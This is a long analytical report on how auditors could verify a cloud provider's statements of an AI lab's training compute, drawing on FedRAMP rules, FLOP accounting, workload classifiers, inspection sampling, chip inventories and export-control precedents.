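### The 2026 rules and automated evidence

FedRAMP has since rewritten its rules. The Consolidated Rules for 2026, published in June, opened a second route, called 20x, to all providers. It requires no agency sponsor. Providers supply data on "key security indicators", which measure the results of their security work, whereas Rev5 requires them to document a long list of controls.

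The rules also replace the Low, Moderate and High levels with classes. The opening dates in the table come from FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), and the certification counts come from FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, published in early November.

| Class | Nearest old level | 20x route | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | Open since 3 August 2026 | 7 |
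| B | Low | Open since 31 August 2026 | 12 from the pilot, none under the full rules |
| C | Moderate | Open since 31 August 2026 | About 14 from the pilot, 1 under the full rules |
| D | High | Not yet open | None |

For Class A, a provider can build on an existing SOC 2 Type 2 report. In October, FedRAMP (2026) was still consulting on the requirements for a pilot of Class D, which is for the most sensitive data. A hyperscaler that wants approval at that level must use Rev5 for now. FedRAMP will accept new Rev5 applications until 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

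FedRAMP's guidance tells assessors to verify that the provider did what it documented and to validate that this produces the intended results. FedRAMP encourages them to use complete data where it answers the question, and to sample where a full check would add little or is impossible. In the earlier example of 1,200 access grants, an assessor with the full log could compare every grant with its approval instead of picking 25. That would remove the sampling uncertainty, but the assessor would still not notice if an engineer had deleted an entry from the log.

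Automation doesn't solve this problem because the data come from the provider's own systems. FedRAMP therefore has assessors examine both the indicators and the systems that produce them. It also holds the provider responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the whole package.

One change gives the provider more control over what customers read. For certifications that come directly from FedRAMP, the assessor no longer has to write a separate report. Instead, the provider includes the assessor's summaries in its own package, and the assessor has to check that the provider hasn't changed their meaning. Lab A would be better off with a report straight from the auditor.

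A reader in A's position would also benefit from FedRAMP's marketplace, which since November has listed the outside resources within each service's scope and shown which of them FedRAMP has certified. Under SOC 2's carve-out method, customers have to look into subcontractors themselves.

FedRAMP has moved from written reports to automated evidence much more in its rules than in practice. It is moving Rev5 packages from Word and Excel to JSON, a format that software can read, and its new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, although some have grace periods. But FedRAMP's latest marketplace count is 559 certified services, only 39 of them under 20x. The other 520, or 93%, came through Rev5, which FedRAMP describes as a point-in-time review based primarily on paperwork. In May 2026 most agencies had yet to review a 20x package, according to FedTech. FedRAMP says agencies already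 use the pilot products widely, but FedScoop quotes FedRAMP admitting that it lacks the data to show this.

The total has grown quickly, given that FedRAMP authorised just over 350 services in its first 13 years. FedRAMP says it cut the final review from more than a year to under 30 days. Over the same period, the government cut the programme's staff to about two dozen and its budget to $10 million, and people who have worked there told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. The number of certifications cannot show whether reviewers have become more efficient or less demanding.

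### Government authority and rival labs

The government can require criteria that no provider would have chosen. FedRAMP has recently used this power less, removing most of the specific values it had set within the NIST controls and expecting providers to define their own. But it could still require evidence that a hyperscaler measures its customers' compute accurately.

FedRAMP currently has little reason to check the meters that count accelerator-hours, because agencies mainly want protection for their own data. Its assessments cover only systems that can directly affect customers' information, and these don't have to include the meters. Lab A therefore could not infer much about lab B's compute statement from the hyperscaler's FedRAMP certificate.

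FedRAMP can also demand evidence and punish a provider that withholds it. A provider that loses its certification risks losing federal business, and the marketplace now shows when a provider is under a corrective action plan. Lying can also be a crime. The Justice Department has indicted a former Accenture employee, alleging that she hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors and told others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Accenture.

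Lab A has none of these powers over B's hyperscaler. If A finds a compute statement unconvincing, its main sanction is to stop honouring the agreement with B. That would do little to deter the hyperscaler, which would probably sell more computing if both labs went back to training as fast as they could.

A's best leverage is over B. A could refuse to hold back unless B's contract with the hyperscaler specifies the criteria for the statement and gives the auditor access to the records. B is a large customer and wants A to believe the statement, so the hyperscaler might well agree. But B would then be the one entitled to enforce the contract, even if the missing evidence would show that B had cheated. A would need its own rights under the contract, or a government willing to enforce the arrangement.

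Even with the government's powers, FedRAMP found it hard to refuse GCC High once agencies depended on it. A could end up in a similar position. Suppose A had delayed two models because of earlier compute statements, and the auditor then reported that a month of logs was missing. To reject the new statement, A's managers would have to end an agreement they had already made sacrifices for, and they might prefer to accept an excuse.

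The labs could reduce this danger without any legal authority. They could specify in advance which records the hyperscaler must produce and in what form, so that nobody could later complain, as Bergin did, that there was no standard. They could also agree that A need not hold back for any quarter until the auditor has checked the statement covering it. That would be awkward for a promise about training runs already under way, because the auditor cannot finish checking a quarter until it has ended.

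## What would a compute statement say, and how could an auditor check the figure?

Before the labs can list the records a hyperscaler must keep, they have to agree on what its compute statement will cover. The statement could give lab B's total compute for the period, an upper bound on the size of B's largest training run, which is what the agreement limits, or a description of what B used the compute for, such as training, experiments or answering customers' queries. Lab A would learn most from the description, but the total is by far the easiest to check.

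### Total compute

The hyperscaler can calculate the total with one multiplication:

FLOP = accelerators × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Suppose B rents 20,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and the statement covers 100 days (a quarter, rounded up). The period lasts 8.64 million seconds, and B's rental totals 48 million accelerator-hours. If every chip ran at peak speed throughout, they would perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.73 × 10^26 FLOP.

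Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40% utilisation, B's total is 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the labs' limit of 10^26. At 60%, it is 1.04 × 10^26. The total passes the limit at about 58%, so an auditor could not tell from B's invoice whether the promise was kept.

Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which assumes a utilisation rate, from an empirical one, which uses measurements from the hardware. The theoretical estimate is good enough for small customers. If B had rented 11,500 accelerators for the same 100 days, it would have stayed under 10^26 FLOP even at constant peak speed, so nobody would need hardware measurements. The hyperscaler does need to take them for a customer of B's size.

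Their estimate of 60,000 H100s for 90 days shows how much the inputs matter. They assume 34% utilisation but do not state the peak speed they used. At 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, those machines would perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

"Utilisation" can mean two different things. In Nvidia's standard monitoring software, it is the share of time in which the chip was running any program, however slowly, so a chip can show 100% while working at 40% of its peak speed. If the hyperscaler put the 100% figure into the formula instead of the 40%, it would report two and a half times B's real compute.

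### Which operations count

A chip's peak speed depends on the numeric format. An H100 handles numbers stored in 8 bits about twice as fast as numbers stored more precisely in 16 bits. If B trained entirely in 8-bit format at 40% of that higher peak, its total would be 1.38 × 10^26 FLOP. A hyperscaler that used the 16-bit peak out of habit would report half as much and put B safely under the limit. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high again for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, but those speeds do not apply to ordinary training.

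The labs therefore have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. They also have to cover integer arithmetic, which would not count toward a limit written strictly in floating-point operations (FLOP). Executive Order 14110 covered both by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

A similar question is whether failed work counts. When a machine crashes, the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats whatever came after it. Suppose B's chips ran at 60% utilisation on a single run, and a tenth of the work was lost this way. The chips performed 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, but only 9.3 × 10^25 went into the finished model, so B broke the limit only if failed work counts.

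In training, the forward pass runs a piece of text through the model, and the backward pass then calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training changes. For each token (a word or part of a word), the forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter and the backward pass about four. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 23 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.3 × 10^13) = 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

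To save memory, however, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them later. If B redoes the whole forward pass, its chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A count based on the hardware would then give 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, while a count based on the model's size would give 5.2 × 10^25, and both would be arithmetically correct.

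The European Commission (2025) has already faced some of these choices in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. An annex on training compute gives one method based on hardware and another based on the model's architecture. According to the news site PPC Land, the Commission counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, as well as for pre-training. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* compares similar methods and finds that standardised ones are needed.

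The safest rule for A is to count every operation the chips perform, including failed and repeated ones. This would make B look slightly worse than a count of useful work would, so B might want a higher limit in return. But the auditor could apply the rule without asking B which work had been useful.

### A ceiling on the largest run

A total below 10^26 is enough to rule out a forbidden run within the period. If the total is 1.04 × 10^26, the hyperscaler has to show that B did not use all of it on one model.

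The layout of the machines can limit how large B's largest run could have been. Suppose 15,000 of B's accelerators are in one building and 5,000 are in another. If no run used both buildings, B's largest run was at most three-quarters of the total, or 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The hyperscaler knows which machines its network connects, and Heim and colleagues suggest that the amount and timing of traffic between machines can show whether they were working on the same job.

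This is good evidence against a run that used both buildings at once, because the machines would have to keep exchanging results. It is weaker evidence against a run in stages, since B could train a model in one building for 50 days, copy it to the other and carry on. The copy might be a few terabytes sent once, which could look much like a backup. The hyperscaler cannot see that the two jobs share a model without looking at B's files.

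A run can also continue after the period a statement covers. At 40% utilisation, B's 20,000 accelerators perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second and would take about 145 days to reach 10^26. A statement for the first 100 days would show a total below the limit, but B could break the limit six and a half weeks later without renting another machine. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total, because the rate can show that a customer has enough capacity for a forbidden run before any single total reaches the threshold.

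A ceiling also depends on what the labs mean by a run. Suppose B trains a large model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^25 to train another to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. Each run is below the limit, but the second model depends on a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that narrow counting rules encourage this kind of gaming, and recommends counting all the compute a developer spends upstream of the final system. A hyperscaler could hardly do that by itself, since it does not know which models B used to make which others, but the total for the period includes both runs.

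### What the compute was for

To describe B's use, the hyperscaler has to classify the jobs on its machines. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to be recognisable from the number of chips, their steady workload, the regular pattern of messages between them and low internet traffic. They proposed that a provider collect examples of known jobs, train a classifier on them, and compare its results with the customer's declarations. Earlier classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy, mostly under controlled conditions, and they thought even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could get a customer reported to a regulator.

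Newer classifiers do somewhat better, and researchers have now tested them against developers who try to hide their training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Its classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

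They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. Its accuracy still averaged 92% on new kinds of disguise, including disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier. On the hardest ones, though, its accuracy was only 43% to 87%.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) got similar results from power measurements alone. They used five-second recordings from a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Disguising training also slowed it by 28% to 69%. A lab whose training runs at half speed has to rent twice as many accelerator-hours for the same run, and those hours appear on its bill.

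These results make a description of use more plausible than it was in 2024, but they come from a much smaller scale. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments took about 117 GPU-hours on machines with at most eight GPUs, while B has 48 million accelerator-hours on 20,000 accelerators. The larger scale may help the classifier, because it would have many chances to identify a run that lasts for weeks, or hurt it, because B's engineers have far more ways to arrange the work. An accuracy measured on eight chips therefore may not apply to a whole cluster.

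The errors could also greatly distort the reported split. Suppose B devotes half of its 48 million accelerator-hours to disguised training, and the classifier recognises only 43% of it. If the classifier also mislabels 3% of the other half as training, the statement would report about 11 million hours of training instead of 24 million.

Even a perfect classifier would not be enough, because it can recognise only what the chips are doing, and the labs' agreement may depend on why B is doing it. A lab that generates synthetic training data runs a finished model, which looks like inference to any sensor, but the European Commission counts that work as training compute. Much of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks, looks like inference for the same reason. To establish the purpose of the work, the hyperscaler would need B's explanation and the auditor would need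 B's internal records.

### The compute provisioning audit

The nearest existing proposal comes from export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a "compute provisioning audit" for foreign cloud providers that buy American chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export rules, might one day let these providers buy the chips only if they supplied no more than a certain amount of compute to non-US customers. The audit would check whether they kept to that limit.

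The provider first collects its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, and any measurements of utilisation or power. It then calculates each customer's compute with the formula above. If it cannot measure utilisation, it may use a default value or infer one from power consumption. Next, it adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed. Finally, it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

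Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as novel, medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive. "Novel" means nobody uses it for export controls or in other verification systems. "Medium" means it gives meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated actor could get around it. They say the ratings reflect their own judgement, not empirical tests.

Avellar and Grunewald's audit leaves out most of what an auditor does, because it assigns all four steps to the cloud provider. Comparing jobs with billed hours is useful, but both records come from the provider, and a dishonest provider could make them agree. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge in their conclusion that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or chip owner. Such methods may be enough for an agency with powers to investigate, but lab A needs the auditor to do the checking first.

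That would probably change the invasiveness rating too. By Avellar and Grunewald's definition, a relatively invasive method does not need ongoing access to proprietary operational data, but an auditor would need such access to examine B's allocation logs and utilisation every quarter.

G42, a technology company and cloud provider in Abu Dhabi, has announced plans that sound similar. According to a February report in The National (2026), the company said it intended to develop an "assurance framework" for the advanced American chips it operates. G42 wants to verify where the chips are and who controls them, provide continuous information about how customers use them, and track "compute utilization" cryptographically. It also plans formal channels to the relevant regulators.

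G42 did not mention an independent auditor, a total in FLOP or a tolerated error. It promised "token-level tracking" without explaining the term. If the term means counting the tokens that AI models process, G42 could not convert the count to FLOP without knowing the size of each model. The framework is also meant to show governments that G42 is using its chips as permitted, rather than to tell a customer's rivals how much computing the customer did. Avellar and Grunewald describe the framework as still under development and suggest that methods like theirs could support it.

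### Tests an auditor could run

An auditor of B's compute statement could start with the records that Avellar and Grunewald list, but would have to compare them with evidence from outside the hyperscaler wherever possible. The auditor would need to test each part of the formula separately.

The auditor checks the accelerator-hours by comparing the allocation log, which shows the machines assigned to B, with the invoices. Suppose the log shows 48 million hours and the invoices show 46.5 million. If the hyperscaler did not charge for the other 1.5 million hours because machines had broken down, B did no computing in them. If it gave B those hours free as a sales incentive, B could have performed 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in them at 40% utilisation. The auditor therefore has to check repair records and credit notes before deciding whether the difference matters. Bank statements can also show whether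 B paid the invoiced amounts, and they come from a bank with no stake in the labs' agreement.

The auditor needs an inventory to check the number and speed of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe inspections in which the inspector checks the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the records. They warn that people can stage what an inspector sees. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included putting manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works.

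For a compute statement, the worry is less that the chips are fake than that they are better than the inventory says. If 2,000 of B's 20,000 accelerators were twice as fast as listed, the maximum total would rise by 10%, to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The auditor could run a short speed test on some of the machines and compare the results with the manufacturer's specifications and purchase invoices. (Finding whole racks that are missing from the inventory is a separate and harder problem.)

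Utilisation is harder to check because it changes with B's software. The auditor could draw 400 accelerator-hours at random from the allocation log and recalculate the utilisation for each one from the chip's counters. Suppose the average is 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × 15 / √400, or about 1.5 points. B's total would then be between 6.7 × 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the limit. If the average had been 57%, the same margin would have extended past the critical 58%, and the auditor would have needed a bigger sample.

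That margin covers only sampling error. It is valid only if the counter readings are accurate, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's own software collects them. An operator could invent readings or replay old ones from a legitimate job. Unless the chips sign their readings or somebody installs independent sensors, the auditor has to look for other evidence that would be hard to reconcile with false readings.

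An auditor could check the figure against electricity bills, which come from the power company rather than the hyperscaler. Suppose each accelerator, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle. B's 20,000 accelerators would use about 67 gigawatt-hours if they were all busy for the full 100 days, and about 43 if half were idle throughout. A hyperscaler that reported busy machines as idle would have trouble explaining the extra electricity.

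The bill is much less useful for distinguishing 40% utilisation from 60%. Heim and colleagues note that power use does not rise in simple proportion to performance, although calibrating a device can improve the estimate. The bill also covers the data centre's other customers. To find B's share, the auditor would need meters inside the building, which normally belong to the hyperscaler.

The auditor then recalculates the total from the raw records, using its own software and the counting rules in the agreement. Checking only the hyperscaler's arithmetic would not catch incorrect inputs, such as the wrong peak speed.

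B could give the auditor another check by disclosing the size of its largest model and the amount of text used to train it. If the training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, came to 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a period in which the hyperscaler reported 6.9 × 10^25, at least one figure would have to be wrong. Agreement would be less conclusive, because B and the hyperscaler could have prepared their figures together. But they would then have to keep the false figures consistent with the invoices, the power bills and B's training logs.

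### Why greenhouse gas statements are a closer precedent than SOC 2

The comparison with SOC 2 first fails here, because an auditor of a compute statement has to determine how large an error is. A SOC 2 auditor tests controls and can count each missing access approval as one failure. In a compute statement, the hyperscaler could record 99.9% of its readings correctly and still halve B's total by choosing the wrong numeric format. It could also lose hundreds of readings without measurably changing the total.

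Controls still matter, if only because nobody can check all the data. At one reading per second, 20,000 accelerators produce about 173 billion readings of each counter in 100 days. The auditor has to rely partly on the software that collects and adds up the readings, so they must test who can change it.

Accountants already give assurance on companies' greenhouse gas emissions, a physical quantity that companies partly measure and partly estimate. A factory might multiply the fuel it burned by an emission factor, the amount of carbon dioxide each unit of fuel releases. In 2012 the IAASB issued ISAE 3410, a standard for checking such totals. ISSA 5000, its newer standard for sustainability reports in general, replaces it for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

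The calculation has much the same form as the one for compute. Fuel corresponds to accelerator-hours, and the emission factor to the operations performed in each hour. The auditor can check the fuel against suppliers' invoices, as the auditor of a compute statement would check chips and electricity. ISAE 3410 also divides the check of the total into separate questions, including whether the emissions occurred, whether any are missing, and whether the company assigned them to the right period. These questions all apply to B's 48 million accelerator-hours.

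ISAE 3410 also requires the audit team to be competent in measuring emissions as well as in assurance, which in practice often means bringing in engineers. The team must consider whether to visit the most important sites, and must state in its report that the figures are inherently uncertain. An accounting firm auditing a compute statement would similarly need people who understand how AI labs use their chips, and some of the best qualified would presumably work for labs or hyperscalers.

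Emissions reporting is also a useful precedent because companies publish their figures for investors and regulators, who are often not their customers. A is also an outsider and needs a figure it can use without studying the hyperscaler's system.

Compute statements differ from emissions reports in three ways. A fuel's carbon content is fairly stable and a laboratory can measure it again next year, but B's utilisation may change every time its engineers rewrite some code, and nobody can repeat last March's training run to check it. Companies also have widely used rules for counting emissions, such as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whereas A and B would have to write most of theirs. Finally, a factory reports its own emissions, while the hyperscaler would be reporting on a customer that may not want its rivals to know the figure.

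Neither ISAE 3410 nor ISSA 5000 was written for compute, so an auditor would probably work under the general standards and borrow methods from these two. That would leave far fewer methods to invent, but auditors would still need an agreed way to treat numeric formats and failed work. Without one, two competent auditors could give different totals for the same machines.

### How much error to tolerate

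No auditor could promise that B used exactly 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the labs have to say how large an error can be before the auditor must object. Auditors call an error material if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of the report's users. For A, a material error is one large enough to hide a broken promise.

According to PPC Land, the European Commission has said that developers' figures for training compute must be accurate to within 30%. Developers must also keep records of how they made the estimate, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. The EU's rules for verifying industrial emissions are far stricter, and generally set the threshold for a material error at 5% of the total, or 2% for the largest emitters.

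A larger tolerance leaves B less room below the limit. If the true total may be 30% higher than the reported one, A can be confident that B stayed under 10^26 only when the reported total is 7.69 × 10^25 or less. The table gives the equivalent figures for other tolerances, and the utilisation at which B's 20,000 accelerators would reach each figure in 100 days.

| True total may exceed the reported one by | Highest reported total that stays within the limit (FLOP) | B's utilisation at that total |
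|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.80 × 10^25 | 56.7% |
| 5% | 9.52 × 10^25 | 55.1% |
| 10% | 9.09 × 10^25 | 52.6% |
| 30% | 7.69 × 10^25 | 44.5% |

At 40% utilisation, B passes under every row, including the Commission's 30%. At 50%, it passes under the first three. B could therefore either pay for more precise measurement or stay further below the limit, and a lab already well below the limit might sensibly choose the cheaper, less precise measurement.

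A tolerance of 5% looks hard to meet for a customer like B. In the sampling example above, the margin on utilisation alone came to almost 4% of the total, and the auditor would also have to allow for disputed hours and inaccurate counters. A bigger sample would reduce the sampling error but not the error from the counters. Ten per cent seems a more realistic starting point, though the labs would need a trial on real machines to find out whether an auditor could meet it.

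The tolerance should apply only to measurement error. If the hyperscaler uses the wrong peak speed for a twentieth of B's work, the auditor should make it correct the mistake, even if the total stays within 10%. Otherwise the hyperscaler could use the tolerance to keep errors in its favour.

The labs should also agree on the tolerance before anyone knows B's total. Suppose the hyperscaler reports 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the auditor's tests suggest that the true figure could be as high as 1.02 × 10^26. If the agreement sets a tolerance of 5%, the auditor has to do more testing and, if the doubt remains, qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Without an agreed tolerance, B and the hyperscaler could argue that a 10% error is normal for this kind of measurement, and A would have no standard to cite in response.

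## Could an auditor find computing that the provider left out?

An auditor who tests the figure for B's compute starts from an entry in the hyperscaler's records. If the allocation log shows that B held a certain machine on 14 May, the auditor can look for the invoice, the payment and the chip's counter readings for that day, and a false entry will probably conflict with one of them. If the hyperscaler left the machine out of the log, the auditor has no entry to check. Accountants therefore test completeness in the opposite direction. They start from evidence of an event, such as a warehouse's delivery note, and check whether the books include it. For a compute statement, the auditor would start from the machines and ask whose work each one did.

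B would have to hide a lot of computing to break the labs' limit. At 40% utilisation, its 20,000 declared accelerators perform 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so it would need about 9,000 undeclared ones to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, these would draw more than 12 megawatts. An auditor is more likely to find something this large than a single bad transaction, but only if they look in the right place.

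### Where undeclared computing could be

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, examines how states could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. A verifier would check that declarations about the use of AI chips are true and that the declared uses obey the rules. It would also look for undeclared uses of known clusters and for undeclared clusters. If it succeeded at all three tasks, it would detect every large use of AI chips.

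B and the hyperscaler could cheat in three ways. The hyperscaler could under-report the utilisation of B's 20,000 declared accelerators. It could run extra work for B on its other machines and record it under another name. Or B could use a data centre that is missing from the auditor's list, whether it belongs to the hyperscaler or to somebody else. Recalculating B's utilisation would catch only the first.

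A strong check in one place does not make up for a weak one elsewhere. Suppose the auditor has a 95% chance of catching a false utilisation figure, a 76% chance of catching a mislabelled job and a 20% chance of finding an undeclared data centre. If B knows this, it will use the undeclared data centre, which leaves A with about a 20% chance that B is caught. Baker and colleagues make this argument but note that it ignores costs. Filling a secret data centre costs far more than changing a label, so B might accept a higher risk of discovery to save money.

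B could also split the work between 5,000 extra accelerators on mislabelled machines and another 5,000 in an undeclared data centre. The two would break the limit only when combined. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each search at perhaps half the amount that matters. B is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP below the limit, so the auditor should pursue any unexplained use above roughly 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

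### Sampling the machines the auditor knows about

Suppose the hyperscaler has 200,000 accelerators in 40 data halls, with 5,000 in each. Over 100 days, they provide 480 million accelerator-hours. B's declared share is 48 million. B also uses 10,000 other accelerators for a total of 24 million accelerator-hours, which the log lists under a different customer. Including those hours, B's true total is 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

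If the log has 10,000 entries for the period and the concealed job is one of them, an auditor who draws 25 entries at random has a 0.25% chance of picking it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to draw 9,500.

The auditor is much more likely to find the concealed job by sampling accelerator-hours instead of entries. The job is one entry in 10,000, but it takes up 5% of all the accelerator-hours. If the auditor picks 25 pairs of a machine and an hour at random, and asks what each machine was doing then, the chance that at least one pair falls within the concealed job is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%. With 59 pairs, it is 95%. Accountants often sample money in the same way, so a large invoice is more likely to be picked than a small one.

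B would gain little by splitting the job into small pieces. If the pieces filled 500 of the 10,000 entries, 5% of the entries would be false, and a sample of 25 would also have a 72% chance of including at least one false entry. The auditor could do both kinds of sampling and look at all the largest entries too.

These figures are valid only if the auditor recognises a false entry on seeing it, which may be the harder part. The 10,000 accelerators might be logged as belonging to a company called C. To test that, the auditor needs C's contract and evidence that C paid, and may have to ask C what it used the machines for. The auditor therefore cannot establish from B's records alone that B's total is complete, and must also seek evidence about customers who never joined the agreement and may object to the search.

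Some false labels are easier to disprove than others. If the provider logs the machines as idle, metered electricity use will be about 24 gigawatt-hours too high, because each accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and only 0.4 when idle. If the provider logs them under a customer with no plausible need for them, the auditor can ask why. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A hyperscaler that trains its own models can hide B's job better by recording it as its own research. The auditor then has no outside customer to ask and no payment to trace, and the electricity use matches the log.

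### Visiting data halls

The auditor could also inspect the halls. Suppose the extra work for B occupies two of the 40 halls, and the auditor visits ten at random. The chance of missing both is (30/40) × (29/39), or 56%, so the chance of finding at least one is 44%. With 20 visits, it rises to 76%.

This calculation depends on two generous assumptions: that the auditor's list includes every hall, and that a visit to a hall with hidden work always reveals that work. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

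| Halls visited | Visits always reveal the hidden work | Visits reveal it half the time | Both halls are missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 24% | 0% |
| 20 | 76% | 44% | 0% |
| All on the list | 100% | 75% | 0% |

A visit is more useful for counting machines than for learning who is using them, because an accelerator working for B looks the same as one working for a hospital. The visitor can confirm that the hall has 5,000 running accelerators, but to find out who is using them, the visitor has to match their serial numbers to the allocation log and check that the names in it are accurate. The visitor also sees the hall on only one day, and B could have used it for the ten weeks before. A short-notice visit is therefore more useful if the hyperscaler must keep its detailed logs for the whole period.

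Repeated visits improve the odds if the work stays in place. If the auditor picks ten halls at random from all 40 each quarter, the chance of finding at least one of the two hidden halls within a year is 90%. The auditor should not visit ten new halls each quarter instead. That would cover all 40 by the end of the year, but after three quarters the hyperscaler would know which ten were left and could move the work elsewhere.

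Even careful inspections can also miss activity at sites the inspectors don't visit. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, used to rely heavily on routine inspections of facilities. This contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to use a much broader range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities.

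The IAEA also checks a facility's design, and visits during construction, so that nobody can add hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. An auditor who arrives after the building is finished could compare the floor area with the plans. They could also compare the power supply with the declared machines, since an undeclared hall would still need electricity and cooling.

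### An independent list

An auditor who checks only the halls and chips on the hyperscaler's own lists will never find any that the lists omit, so the auditor needs a list that the hyperscaler did not write. The best starting point is the chip maker's sales records. Suppose they show that the hyperscaler bought 210,000 accelerators, but its inventory contains only 200,000. Comparing the totals would reveal the gap. If the totals are hard to compare, perhaps because the purchases took place over several years, the auditor can sample serial numbers from the chip maker's records and ask the hyperscaler to show where each chip is. A sample of 25 has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 10,000 chips missing from the inventory, and a sample of 100 has a 99% chance.

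The hyperscaler might explain that it sold the missing chips, in which case the buyer should have them, or that they broke. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them per year. At that rate, a fleet of 210,000 would lose about 950 a year. The study is small and other data centres may treat their chips worse, but a hyperscaler that wrote off 10,000 would have to explain why it lost more than ten times that number.

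Chip makers' records are also incomplete. Many chips pass through server manufacturers, distributors and resellers before they reach a data centre. Nvidia might know which distributor bought a batch but not who has it now. Avellar and Grunewald think that following every chip through this network would be infeasible, and they warn that people can forge the documents. Their proposed check therefore traces a random sample of chips. It works best against cheats of low to moderate sophistication.

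Some hyperscalers also design their own accelerators. Google's TPUs, for example, have no outside seller whose sales records an auditor could use. The auditor would have to turn to the few companies that make the chips and their components. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators use. The paper argues that this concentration makes it feasible to track new chips. But no manufacturer is obliged to show its orders to an accounting firm that works for two AI labs.

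American export rules already require a similar inventory for some data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User status for data centres that the US government has vetted in advance to receive advanced chips. These data centres must keep inventory logs. Twice a year, they must also report to BIS which chips they received, when, who took delivery, and how they are using the compute, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Companies that re-export chips to them separately report the quantities and values, also twice a year, so BIS can compare the buyer's reports with the seller's. A validated end user may move the chips within the country only to another of its own authorised locations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

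BIS has much less information about other data centres. Avellar and Grunewald note that its licence and export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are on the site today. Ordinary export rules do not require inventory logs.

A's auditor could check the hyperscaler's inventory against the reports that validated end users send to BIS. These reports concern chips sent abroad, so they would not help with data halls in Virginia or Texas. The auditor would also need permission to see BIS's copies. Copies from the hyperscaler would be weaker evidence, because the hyperscaler could change them.

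### The Super Micro indictment

Even a good list of serial numbers may not be enough if the inspector checks only the labels. The alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme is an example. In March 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three men, one of whom co-founded the company and sat on its board. Super Micro said the indictment does not name the company itself (Fortune, 2026).

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes allegations that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 while pretending that it would use them itself. Prosecutors say that the defendants and others sent large numbers of the servers to China without the required licences. They also say that the defendants used thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's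 compliance team, and set out some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. The three men are presumed innocent.

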